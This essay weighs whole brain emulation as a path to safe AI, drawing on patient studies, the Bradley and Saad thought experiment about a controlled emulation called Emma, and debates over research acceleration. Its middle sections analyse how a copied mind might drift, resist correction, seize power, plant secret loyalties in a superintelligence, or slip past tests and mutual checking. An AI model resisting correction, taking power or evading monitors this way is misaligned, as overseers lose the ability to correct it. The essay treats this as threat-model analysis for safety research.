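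Small experiments of this kind can be unreliable. A well-known 2005 study found that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people more willing to trust strangers with money, but a much larger replication in 2020 found no overall effect.

### People who keep their character

Much of the evidence on the other side is less systematic. In hemispherectomy, surgeons remove or disconnect one half of the brain, usually in a child with severe epilepsy. Many of these children walk, talk and go to school. In a 1997 review of 58 cases, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital wrote that they were awed by how well the children's memory, personality and sense of humor had survived, though this was an impression rather than a measurement. Young brains can also reorganize themselves more than adult brains can, and in many cases disease had already damaged the half that surgeons removed.

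In a better-controlled study by Lockwood and colleagues, the 15 patients with damage outside the ventromedial region worked as hard for a stranger as healthy people did, and statistical tests moderately favored no difference. So whether brain damage makes people selfish depends on which part of the brain is damaged.

Surgery under deep cooling is evidence against the idea that a person depends on continuous brain activity that no scan could record. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation, often for 20 minutes or more. Electrical activity in the cortex stops. Most patients wake with their memories and character apparently intact, although strokes and lasting problems with thinking do occur. Whatever makes them who they are must have been stored in something that survives the loss of this activity. This makes it more plausible that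 a person could be copied from preserved tissue. It doesn't show that the connections between neurons are enough, because the receptors and other proteins at each synapse survive the cooling too.

### What an emulation would have to capture

The clinical findings involve three kinds of disturbance, which emulation plans cover to different degrees.

| What was disturbed | Main evidence | Effect on motivation | Coverage in current emulation plans |
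|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Ventromedial injury; frontotemporal dementia | Less concern for others, often with good memory | Good, if the map is accurate in the regions that matter |
| Chemical signalling | Dopamine agonists; single doses of citalopram or levodopa | New compulsions; changed reluctance to cause harm | Partial; scans could label some receptors, but standard models omit signals that act on whole regions |
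| Learning | Agonist users learning from gains and losses; ventromedial patients learning to help others | Gradual change in what people pursue | Poor; most models keep long-term synapse strengths fixed |

The categories overlap. Agonists disturb a chemical signal, but much of the harm seems to come from what patients learn while the signal is wrong. Damaged wiring can also impair learning. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* describes 28 patients who had to learn by trial and error which choices won points. Relative to trials on which nobody benefited, they were less accurate when the points went to another person than people with healthy brains or damage elsewhere were.

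So the memo's division between robust wiring and fragile chemistry is too simple, because changes to the wiring of the ventromedial cortex can easily alter motives. It is more useful to distinguish the parts of the brain that set what a person cares about from the parts that mostly do other work. A team with limited time for proofreading could reasonably check the parts that set motives most carefully.

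Chemical signalling would be harder to get right than the table may suggest. Dopamine acts through five types of receptor, and the balance between them appears to matter. Most of the commonly prescribed dopamine agonists act much more strongly than levodopa on the D3 type, which is concentrated in reward regions, and they cause compulsions more often. A scan that recorded dopamine receptors without distinguishing the types would miss this balance. Staining can label only about twenty proteins, and dopamine's receptors would take up five of them, leaving the rest for serotonin, oxytocin and everything else.

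Learning is the largest gap, since the rules by which synapses change are still mostly unknown. An emulation with fixed synapses would at least avoid the compulsions that slowly develop in some Parkinson's patients, because it could not learn them.

### How far patients resemble emulations

Most of a patient's brain still works normally. A dopamine agonist disturbs one chemical system, and the others keep working and may compensate. An error in an emulation's model of one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type at once, and the models of neighboring cells might be wrong too. The memo's author adds that bad update rules could push an emulation into states that no biological brain can enter, in which case clinical studies couldn't help predict its behavior. The author thinks it quite possible that an upload would be "effectively drunk or insane". Judging from the patients, obvious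 insanity would be less dangerous than a change that is harder to notice, because nobody would give an obviously insane copy important work.

There are also reasons emulations might do better. Doctors choose an agonist dose to relieve stiffness and accept the side effects, whereas the builders of an emulation would try to reproduce normal chemistry and could adjust it until the copy behaved normally. Patients are also often depressed, and their disease affects the brain in other ways. Some of Baig and colleagues' patients got better when their lives improved. One said she stopped overspending after joining several community groups.

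The published record is also biased toward cases in which the patient changed. A surgeon who removes a tumor and sees no change in the patient has nothing to write up, and Gage is famous because his case was so strange. Well-designed cohorts like Corvol's correct for this by following everyone who fits the criteria, but most research on frontal injury can't because the patients are so rare. Changes that patients hide or don't notice never reach the literature, which biases it in the opposite direction. According to *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, a review of 349 studies, health services still under-recognize these behaviors even in Parkinson's, and evidence on other patients is limited.

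These studies measured whether people gambled, broke the law or would squeeze a handgrip for a stranger. None measured the motives that matter most for AI safety, such as willingness to admit an embarrassing mistake to a supervisor, accept being switched off, or give up an advantage that nobody else knew about. Researchers could test some of these in existing patients for far less than it would cost to scan a brain, for example by checking whether people who start an agonist become less honest about errors in their own work.

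## Arguments about partial copies, drift and power

An emulated researcher might be copied, run at five times human speed and put in charge of designing a superintelligence. No patient has ever been in any of these situations, so for now only argument can suggest how such a person would behave. There are four main reasons to doubt that inherited human motives would be enough to make the copy safe. Machine learning used to complete the copy might introduce motives that aren't human. Human motives might drift once the copy was running. Even a perfect copy might seize power if it had the chance, or refuse to let anyone correct it.

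### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Engineers could try to fill the gaps left by a scan, above all the update rules, by training. They would put adjustable values in place of each unknown mechanism, then tune them until the emulation did well at some task or reproduced the person's recorded behavior. Benson-Tilsen argues that this would undermine the reason for copying a brain in the first place:

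1. Nobody can measure some of the mechanisms that make a human brain work, especially the slow ones.
2. Training finds mechanisms that give good results, but many different mechanisms can give the same results.
3. Most of those mechanisms will be useful without being human, and it is much easier to score a copy for usefulness than for being humanlike or good.
4. A copy completed this way is therefore only partly human, and each gap filled by training weakens the presumption that it has human values.

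Benson-Tilsen imagines a nearly complete emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning rules take effect. A small error would be enough to cause this. Suppose a trained rule strengthened one group of synapses by 1 percent a day more than the real rule would. After 30 seconds the excess would be about 0.0003 percent, which no test of behavior could detect. After 70 days the synapses would be twice as strong as they should be, and an emulation running at five times human speed would reach that point in two weeks. Real brains have mechanisms that stop synapses from strengthening without limit, so the error might level off, but the builders would have to get those mechanisms right too.

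The best reply is that a brain's wiring may leave little room for training to produce anything inhuman. Lappalainen's team trained their model of fly vision only to detect motion well, and it still matched recordings of real neurons. That is encouraging, but the connectome had already fixed most of the model's structure. Detecting motion also takes only a fraction of a second, so the training did not have to find any rules for how the brain learns. Nobody has shown that the same method can recover rules that act over days or weeks.

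Builders could also train the missing parts to match biology rather than to perform well, as Zanichelli and colleagues hope to do with data from small animals. Benson-Tilsen objects that their main example, the link between a synapse's size and its strength, covers only one electrical property, and not how cells change their gene activity or shape over hours and days.

Another reply is that a mind probably doesn't depend on the position of every molecule, so many of the gaps may not matter. This is surely true to some extent, but someone still has to find out which details can be left out, and the hardest to identify are those whose absence matters only after a week.

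The argument seems right about training only for performance. How much it counts against a particular emulation depends on which parts the builders measured and which they fitted by training. A trained substitute in the balance circuits would be much less worrying than one in the rules by which the person learns from praise, failure or other people's pain.

### Drift

Everyone's values change somewhat over time, but an emulation could also alter its own program, the most direct way for its values to shift. Some supporters of emulation want emulations to do this to become smarter. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks self-modification could probably go well with safeguards, accepts that people might damage their values by accident or become corrupt as they grew more powerful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more pessimistic. Its author points out that making someone much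 smarter is a far larger intervention than the drugs that already alter personality, and expects the effects to be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose architecture engineers chose.

People who care about honesty have a reason to refuse changes that would make them less honest. They could change one thing at a time, keep an unmodified copy and ask that copy to judge the result. This gives them an advantage over a program with no wish to stay as it is, but these safeguards may not work for the changes that matter most. Benson-Tilsen's essay *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* uses the term "deep change" for change in the parts of a mind that one would have considered fundamental. Deep change alters a mind's structure rather than fitting new facts into it. A person who became much smarter might come to understand honesty differently, and would then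 be checking their values against a new standard. The unmodified copy would still have the old standard, but might not be able to follow the reasoning behind the new one.

Speed and isolation could cause drift without any self-modification. An emulation running at five times human speed would experience a ten-minute wait for a colleague's reply as 50 minutes, and a ten-year research program as 50 years. Emulations that spent most of that time with copies of themselves would seldom meet anyone who found their ideas strange. Operators could prevent much of this by running the emulation at normal speed and giving it a social life, but they would lose the advantage of speed. The low ceiling on speed also limits drift. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson imagined, an emulation would experience the same program as 10,000 years, and nobody knows what a human mind would be like after that.

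Selection among copies could change a group's values even if no individual changed. In the competitive market for copies that Hanson described, any trait that led employers to make more copies would spread. If 1 percent of an emulated workforce had a trait that got them copied 20 percent more often than the others in each round, they would be about half the workforce after 25 rounds and about 99 percent after 50. The trait might be diligence, but it might also be a willingness to cut corners or to keep quiet about mistakes.

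In 2010, Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to groups of copies. Copies of one person might trust each other far more than strangers do, and groups whose members would accept deletion for the good of the group could outcompete others. He thought such groups could increase the risk that human values would be overridden, though they might also make it easier to solve global coordination problems.

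Both arguments assume competition among many emulations. The first emulations would be so expensive that they would probably form a small team in one institution, which could set a rule for how many copies to run. Selection could still occur if a director kept extending whichever projects reported the most progress, because the most optimistic copies would then do most of the work. Optimism would be a dangerous bias in people deciding whether a superintelligence was safe, but the institution could avoid this selection fairly easily by choosing at random which copies to keep running.

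Restarting the emulation from an earlier saved state would undo drift, but it would also erase what the person had learned since then. A researcher reset to the same saved state every few months would have to rely on notes and would find it hard to build up the understanding that alignment research seems to need.

### Power

Carlsmith thinks nobody should assume the copy would be safe, even if it were perfect and its values never changed. The usual argument for expecting AI to seek power does not depend on AI having alien goals, because power also helps with human goals such as curing a disease, protecting a family or making the world fairer.

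Most people are nevertheless comfortable living among other humans. Carlsmith attributes much of this comfort to the limits civilization puts on what any one person can do, which he calls option control. Someone who wanted to take over the world would need the help of thousands of others and would face police, courts and rivals. Everyday experience is therefore mainly evidence that people behave fairly well when they can't take over, and there is no record of people routinely turning down a takeover that was available and likely to succeed. Emulated researchers who could copy themselves and think better than anyone else might be able to take over.

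Some people are well known for giving up power. George Washington resigned command of the army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, though he could probably have kept either position for longer. But people remember these decisions partly because they were unusual, and Washington could not have been confident of succeeding if he had tried to rule as a dictator.

The best reply to Carlsmith is that people can have a reason to seek power without having a sufficient one. Most people also care about not killing, not betraying their friends and not becoming a tyrant, and these concerns might outweigh whatever they could gain. That seems right for many people when taking power would require obvious violence. The reply is less reassuring when the takeover would be bloodless and the person believed it would save the world, since a conscientious person might then feel obliged to go ahead.

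A takeover by a human emulation might also be less bad than a takeover by an AI with alien goals. A human ruler would probably still want there to be people, friendships and music, while the AI might care about none of them. But rule by an emulation could still be very bad. Very unequal human societies have often treated their weakest members terribly, and an emulated ruler would not have to die of old age.

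How dangerous an emulation would be therefore depends largely on its options. If it runs on 20,000 chips in a guarded building and can only send research reports to people who can turn it off, it has fewer ways to take over than many living politicians have. That protection would weaken as the emulation became smarter and more persuasive. An emulation assigned to design a superintelligence could also give it secret loyalties. Ordinary people could rule this out only if they could check the design, but enhanced people would be enlisted because the problem might be too hard for ordinary researchers.

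### Why people are hard to correct

Many proposals for safe AI aim for a corrigible system, so that its developers can fix any mistakes they made in building it. Carlsmith considers this a poor fit with human motives, since people are not usually content to be the instrument of someone else's will.

Most people would refuse to let their employer edit their values, probably most firmly when the editing was most needed. An emulation whose values had drifted would judge a proposed repair by its new values, and might see the restoration of its old ones as an attack. The wish to keep one's values is the main natural defense against drift, but once drift has happened, it protects the wrong values.

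On the other hand, people accept a good deal of correction when they trust the institution behind it. Judges let higher courts overrule them, and pilots stop flying when they fail a medical exam. Some people with recurring mental illness sign advance directives asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. A volunteer could sign a similar directive before a scan, allowing specified colleagues to pause and repair the copy if it changed in certain ways. Pausing should be easier to accept than deletion, because a copy whose state is saved can resume later.

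This would make many emulations more cooperative than the word "incorrigible" suggests, but not corrigible in the sense AI developers want. Pilots who fail a medical exam can appeal, find another job and keep their personalities. A signed agreement also works only if someone can enforce it after the signer changes their mind.

### What people may do to an emulation

Even if people could control an emulation, some ways of doing so might be seriously wrong. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if an AI system deserves moral consideration, making it safe could easily involve mistreating it. They develop the argument through Emma, a fictional emulation that a company builds in 2080 by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers.

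The company repeatedly tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. When she behaves badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It trains her to feel fear or stress when she has unwanted thoughts. For routine office work, it finds that she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant vacation, so it keeps returning her to that moment.

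Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma. The company creates her to be used, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labor, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They don't claim an ethical process is impossible, but they think developers would have to avoid or justify every item on the list.

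Emma goes through about ten million years of experience during one stage of testing that takes less than two calendar years. At the speeds and prices estimated for early emulations, this would require running about a million of them at once and would cost roughly $700 trillion in total. A real project would do far less, but deleting even one person, or deceiving them about their whole life, would still be wrong.

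Each of the main methods of controlling an emulation raises its own problems:

| Method | Use in making the emulation safe | Possible wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Repairs faults; removes dangerous motives | Brainwashing; stunting | Restoring only what the scan or model got wrong, with the person's agreement |
| Copying | Provides more researchers and an unmodified reference | Creating people only to use them; exploitation | Asking the person first; guaranteeing each copy a future and fair terms of work |
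| Testing in false situations | Reveals what the person would do with real power | Deception; secret surveillance; suffering | Prior consent to occasional deception; no cruel scenarios |
| Switching off | Stops a dangerous copy | Destruction | Saving its state, with a binding promise to restart it |

These remedies are only partial. Bradley and Saad point out that saving copies leaves open what eventually happens to them. An institution that kept a thousand people paused and never restarted them would treat them little better than one that deleted them.

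Consent is more promising for an emulated volunteer than for Emma. Emma could not consent to the process that made her, because she did not yet exist as a coherent person, and any later consent would be a product of the training. A researcher who volunteers for a scan is already a competent adult, and the copy would remember agreeing. This removes one of the strongest objections to how the company treats Emma. But Bradley and Saad note that consent at one time doesn't guarantee consent later, especially if the person's psychology changes. If the copy wanted to withdraw, its operators would have to choose between respecting its wishes and holding it to a promise made by someone who had never been a copy.

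Compensation would not excuse every harm either. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's observation that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't make it acceptable to punch her in the nose. They also doubt that a company must mistreat emulations because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. If every company reasoned this way, together they would create the race they feared.

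Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be conscious. In a 2020 survey cited by Bradley and Saad, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards accepting that future AI systems could be conscious, and 22 percent rejected the idea or leaned towards rejecting it. The case for consciousness is stronger for an emulation than for most AI because an emulation copies the brain of a conscious being. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They argue that even a 1 percent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification for treating her this way, since nobody lets airlines impose risks that large on passengers. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, adds that conscious emulations would probably be vulnerable, and that writers on the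 ethics of emulation have given this less attention than other problems.

Treating copies well conflicts with safety, because secret tests reveal more than announced ones and an edit is easier to make without asking. But the two also support each other to some extent, since a person who discovered that colleagues had deceived them for years and deleted their earlier selves would have an understandable reason to escape. The closer a copy is to the original, the stronger the case for trusting it and the stronger its claim to be treated as that person would have been.

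### The case for trusting a faithful copy

Benson-Tilsen opposes most research aimed at brain emulation, but thinks a true human emulation would be at least mostly aligned and might well be worth the risk, given how dangerous AI already is. The copy would already have human values, including the ones nobody has managed to describe, so nobody would have to write them down or hope that training had instilled them.

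A faithful copy's faults would also be familiar. People have long experience of vanity, ambition and self-deception, and have built institutions to contain them. Carlsmith's argument about power applies at least as strongly to an AI agent with goals nobody understands. An AI might be more corrigible than the copy if developers learn to train that trait reliably. The case for a faithful copy therefore rests mainly on a comparison with AI, and it is strongest if AI systems remain hard to understand and correct.

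It also depends on copying the right parts of the brain. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs a large and fairly uniform learning system, and that innate drives come from elsewhere, including the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Byrnes expects the hypothalamus to contain a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons with specialized jobs, such as tracking loneliness. If some of these groups produce compassion and the desire for approval, they are a large part of what makes humans capable of being good.

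Byrnes estimates that laboratories now characterize about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could speed this up by showing what each group connects to, so that researchers could start with those most likely to matter. Byrnes admits that a connectome alone would not identify the circuits for compassion, because scientists would also need a theory of what to look for. The aim would be to have a basic human connectome by 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short or the work proves difficult.

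Byrnes mainly wants to learn how to give AI good social motives, but the idea would also help people build emulations. They could measure these circuits most carefully and avoid using training to fill gaps in them. Once the copy was running, they could check whether the same groups became active when it learned that a friend was in trouble.

A copy would need the innate circuits, the results of a lifetime's learning and the connections between them. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can make people less willing to work for a stranger's benefit, which suggests that concern for others depends partly on the cortex. This can plausibly be reconciled with Byrnes's view if the deeper circuits supply basic social rewards and the cortex learns which people and actions to attach them to.

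### Testing whether motives survived

A researcher told the McGovern Institute that there is no scientific consensus on how faithful a copy has to be. One reasonable standard is that the copy should differ from the original person no more than that person varies over a similar period. People give somewhat different answers when asked the same question a month apart, so a copy that answered identically every time would be suspicious.

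Scanning destroys the original's brain, so researchers who want to compare the copy with the original would have to collect evidence beforehand, through repeated interviews, recorded decisions and long conversations with friends and rivals. Judges who didn't know which answers came from the copy could then try to tell the two apart. The builders would have to work without seeing some of the records, because a copy trained on all of them would naturally match. This test could detect lost memories and many obvious changes in character, but it would miss slow drift and wouldn't show how the copy would respond to situations the original had never faced, including being copied or having the chance to take over.

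Emulating animals first would catch technical errors with less harm to people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* recommends emulating at least one complete mouse, and perhaps monkeys, before any person. Its author expects the mouse stage to take two to four months, even with help from very advanced AI. Prairie voles might be a better test of motives than mice, because they form lasting bonds with a particular partner. If an emulated vole still preferred its original's partner to a stranger after weeks of new experience, the emulation would have preserved something close to an attachment. But a vole can't break a promise or behave well merely because it suspects a test, so animal trials would miss most of the motives that matter in an institution.

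Long supervised runs would give errors in the update rules time to appear. In one group of Parkinson's patients, compulsive disorders took a median of 23 months to appear. An emulation running at five times human speed would live through that period in about four and a half months, at a cost of around $130 million. It could spend that time doing real work with colleagues who knew the original well. Supervision would still miss slower faults and any motive the emulation acts on only when nobody is watching.

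Passing many tests also proves less than it seems to. If a person passes n independent tests without a failure, their failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 perfect results, it could still be 1 percent. At that rate, someone who made ten important decisions a day would go wrong about once every ten days. The tests would be even weaker evidence of how the person would handle a once-in-a-lifetime temptation, such as a chance to rule the world, because no one can stage that convincingly 300 times for the same person.

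Several emulated people could also check one another, as humans already do to manage ambition and error. They should be copies of different people, because copies of the same person would share blind spots and might be unusually loyal to each other. If each of three checkers had a 20 percent chance of missing a problem, and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. But emulations built with the same software could share a fault. If half of each checker's misses came from a shared fault, all three would miss the problem about 10 percent of the time, and adding more emulations would hardly help. Living colleagues would not have that fault, but they would find the emulations' work harder to check as the emulations became smarter.

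## Whether brain emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Emulating a trusted researcher would require a great deal of new knowledge about how brains think and learn. AI developers could use that knowledge too, long before anyone finished an emulation. If it helped them build superintelligence sooner, the project would cancel out the extra time it was meant to provide.

### Earlier versions of the worry

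Bostrom raised this problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought emulation required very advanced technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. But he expected the research to lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person, before it produced even a distorted human-like mind. He called such links "technology couplings" and warned of another between emulation and the more powerful AI that would follow it. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, similarly said that emulation was not a stable resting point.

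In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) considered whether researchers should share their methods. Openness appears to make the technology safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but it may make the technology more dangerous if computers are always easy to break into. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favored open research and free software. That advice looks worse if the main danger is that AI companies will use the results, because those companies can read published papers.

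According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not speed up AI much, because a project could copy a brain without working out the algorithms the brain uses.

### Why partial success could do harm

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen argued that emulation research is harmful by default:

1. A human emulation requires many separate successes, from mapping the wiring to finding the update rules. Some are much harder than others, so scientists will achieve them gradually.
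2. Long before the last of these successes, scientists will be able to make partial brain emulations, which are working copies of some of the mechanisms that make brains intelligent.
3. AI developers can take those mechanisms, scale them up and train them to do useful work. They don't need the result to be human.
4. The research therefore makes AI more dangerous until somebody completes an emulation, and most projects will stop before then.

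An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as a partial brain emulation, even though it couldn't talk or think, because a developer could put millions of copies into a new kind of AI. An emulated mouse cortex would also count, because someone could enlarge it many times and then train it. Benson-Tilsen thinks solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems in brain emulation would be quite bad, while solving nearly all of them would be very good.

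The harm comes first and the benefit may never come, so even a small side effect can outweigh a large benefit if the project is unlikely enough to succeed. For illustration, if partial results raised the risk of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a finished emulation lowered it by 20, the project would need more than a 10 percent chance of finishing in time to reduce the risk overall.

Benson-Tilsen sees a precedent in AI safety research, some of which helped developers make AI more capable without solving alignment. This view has some support, since safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on human ratings that later made ChatGPT useful.

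One reader replied that AI companies are already improving their systems without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen answered that this undermines the case for emulation too. If an emulation could do something important that AI can't, the project must have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it. This is a good answer to people who want emulations because they expect them to be more capable than AI, but a weaker one to people who expect them to be more trustworthy. An emulation could be no smarter than the AI of its day and still have motives that its colleagues understood.

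### Secrecy, blind copying and frozen synapses

Benson-Tilsen doubts that a project could keep its results secret until the emulation was finished, because the project would be large and last many years. Staff would leave and take their knowledge with them, and even a rumor that some method worked would encourage others to try it. The Manhattan Project had wartime secrecy and lasted only a few years, yet Soviet spies obtained details of the bomb. Secrecy could still delay the spread of partial results, and a delay of a few years might be enough if the project was close to finishing.

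Another idea, close to Koene and Sandberg's, is to copy the brain without understanding it, which might be possible with a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer powerful enough to simulate them all. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but thinks any realistic project would need shortcuts, such as simplified models of neurons, trained substitutes for missing mechanisms and tests on small pieces of tissue. Each shortcut produces something an AI developer could reuse. Besides, a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.

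Byrnes also considers blind copying impractical, but finds this reassuring. Byrnes says even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors. So a developer who wanted to use the brain's methods would have to understand them, and having a copy wouldn't automatically provide that understanding. Another reader pointed out that researchers can record every number inside a language model and still not know what algorithms it has learned. Benson-Tilsen thinks developers wouldn't need much understanding, since they could train a copied component until it became useful. Nobody has tried this with a detailed copy of cortex, so it is unclear who is right.

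A third possibility is to leave out the update rules, which Benson-Tilsen regards as much of what an AI developer would want. The emulation's synapses would then be fixed, and it might behave like the original for perhaps 30 seconds. One reader suggested making many such snapshots and having them work on small parts of a large problem. Benson-Tilsen asked how this would improve on existing AI, which can already do short tasks, and whether any arrangement of 30-second emulations could save the world within five years. The reader's idea avoids most of the danger but also removes most of the reason to emulate an alignment researcher. Benson-Tilsen does allow that emulating only the brain's electrical activity might be useful and fairly easy.

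### Byrnes's defense of connectomics

Byrnes agrees that an organization trying to create true human emulations would probably do more harm than good. The two disagree about connectomics, which means mapping the connections between neurons in a brain. An emulation project would need this work, but scientists can also pursue it for other reasons.

Byrnes thinks the main danger is that someone will work out how the cortex learns and run something similar on a computer. A connectome, or map of a whole brain's connections, would add little to that effort. The cortex has similar circuits throughout, so small laboratories can study a sample of it, and there are already tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A connectome is also a snapshot, which might show what an animal knows but not how it figures out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge,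 so such a snapshot would give AI developers little they lack.

The circuits behind human drives are much less uniform, so Byrnes wants a map that shows scientists where to look for the ones that produce compassion. AI developers can build very capable systems without knowing how to give them good motives. Research on motives is therefore unlikely to happen unless safety researchers push for it, and it should do little to speed up AI.

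Benson-Tilsen finds this partly plausible and does not know whether a connectome alone would help AI developers. Scientists already have a high-quality map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which is some reason to think another map would add little. But human cortex might contain something new, and publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

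Some of the disagreement is about how much to trust such arguments. Benson-Tilsen compares the situation to a used-car lot, where a buyer who can't tell which cars are good should shop elsewhere. AI safety funders have often failed to predict which projects would speed up AI, so Benson-Tilsen starts with a strong presumption against new ones. Byrnes is also suspicious when researchers say they are accepting a small acceleration for the sake of safety, but thinks each case should be assessed separately, giving the harm of speeding up AI a weight that is "high but not infinite".

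They also disagree about what alignment requires. Benson-Tilsen suspects that research that is safe to publish will be too shallow to solve the problem, because it avoids the question of whether a mind will keep its values as it examines and changes itself. Byrnes replies that nobody demands a solution to this before handing the world to the next generation of humans. Benson-Tilsen answers that the next generation will be human, whereas an AI's values have to come from somewhere else.

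The remaining disagreement is about how much time is left. Benson-Tilsen thinks advanced AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and that treaties, academic norms and social stigma could delay it considerably. Given a 30-year pause, Benson-Tilsen would not give up two of those years for an extra 0.1 percent chance of solving alignment within ten years, but says these may be "straw numbers". Byrnes puts the chance of having more than 20 years somewhat below 50 percent and thinks that stopping basic research everywhere is extremely unlikely. On that view, slow projects such as connectomics should start now, and their data would also help enhanced people if they eventually take over alignment research.

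Byrnes's case also depends on having enough time. A basic human connectome in 2040 would not help people who had to align a superintelligence in 2028. The exchange ended without agreement, and neither side had estimated how much a connectome would speed up AI.

### How much AI has learned from the brain

The US government has already funded a direct test of whether mapping a brain helps AI. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the intelligence agencies' research organization, IARPA, wanted to know whether scientists could "reverse-engineer" the brain to improve AI. Its MICrONS program, which produced the cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex, was partly meant to build algorithms that could recognize objects from very few examples. IARPA reports that in mid-2019 the program showed for the first time that a "neurally informed" algorithm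 could beat the state of the art.

That was a success, but it has had no obvious influence on the language models behind most of the progress since. Most of the important ideas in AI owe little to neuroscience, according to the sceptical 2026 memo on brain emulation. Of the 20 ideas it classifies, only two have a strong connection to neuroscience: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks that developers later used to recognize images. Five have a weak connection, and the other 13 have none, including the transformer, the design that most language models use. The most recent idea with a strong connection dates from 1989.

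The memo uses this history to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive if $100 million were invested in emulation. It values a year of relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion. Multiplying the investment's share of that amount by neuroscience's share of AI progress gives a fraction of a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
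| Acceleration of AI | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central estimate is therefore about a day. If that is right, the effect is hundreds of times smaller than the two years in Benson-Tilsen's example.

An average speedup of a day could include a small chance of a much larger one. The memo also considers a world in which AI progress stalls because it lacks some insight from the brain. It assumes that such a discovery has a 20 percent chance per decade and would bring AI forward by five years. A project with 7 percent of a year's funding would then have about a 1 in 700 chance of making the discovery. The average speedup would be two or three days, but people who fear extinction might not see a small risk of losing five years as equivalent to losing a few days for certain.

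The estimate is also for a project that is very small by the standards of human emulation. The memo puts the cost of the measurements needed to find the update rules at up to $10 billion, a hundred times as much. If the effect grew in proportion, those measurements alone would bring AI forward by about 80 days. The true figure could be lower, because we usually learn less from later experiments than from early ones. It could also be much higher, because these measurements concern learning, while the memo's 3 percent is an average over all kinds of relevant neuroscience.

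Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the historical record settles much. On this view, AI has taken little from brains because neuroscientists have not yet found much worth taking, and a project that came close to emulating a person would change that. The memo's method can't rule this out because it is based on the assumption that future research will resemble past research. The memo is therefore more convincing about the next $100 million of research than about the last stages of a successful project.

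### Companies that want the brain's algorithms

At least one well-funded company is looking for the kind of knowledge that worries Benson-Tilsen. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a report in *Wired* that Flourish has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money raised came from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the company in 2025.

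Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than today's models. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be important in how the cortex processes information. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists as saying the data will support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Deutscher reports that, before then, it wants to offer a model for consumer devices that can keep learning as people use it.

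Benson-Tilsen also names Astera Neuro, which has a similar plan. The Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments, according to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*.

Flourish's existence makes it harder to argue that AI developers would ignore a useful discovery about the brain. It doesn't show that there is such a discovery to make, since investors often back ideas that fail. An emulation project would also do less additional harm if Flourish made the same discoveries anyway, as it may. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think this justifies emulation research in general, because an unusually insightful team could still find something Flourish missed. But if Flourish or another group had already worked out the dangerous algorithms and not yet turned them into a powerful AI, Benson-Tilsen thinks racing to complete an emulation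 could be worth trying.

### If AI is already close, or development has paused

In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If that is right, scientists could hardly measure the update rules, build a useful partial emulation and get it into a leading AI system in time to speed up dangerous AI. A complete emulation would not be ready by then either, so unless somebody delayed AI, the research would do little harm or good.

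The objection that emulation research would speed up dangerous AI is weaker during a pause, because companies could not legally use partial emulations to train more capable frontier systems. A long pause would also give a project time to get through the harmful middle stages and finish. That raises its chance of success, which is central to whether the research is worth the risk. One reader concluded that governments should fund emulation once they had banned research on advanced AI.

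Benson-Tilsen replied that emulation research is a form of that research. A pause that works by restricting large collections of chips would be vulnerable to any discovery that let people build powerful AI with fewer chips. Brains learn from far less data than language models and run on about 20 watts, so their algorithms are a plausible source of such a discovery. Flourish is looking for efficiency gains of this kind. An emulation project could therefore make a pause harder to enforce even if everyone involved obeyed the rules.

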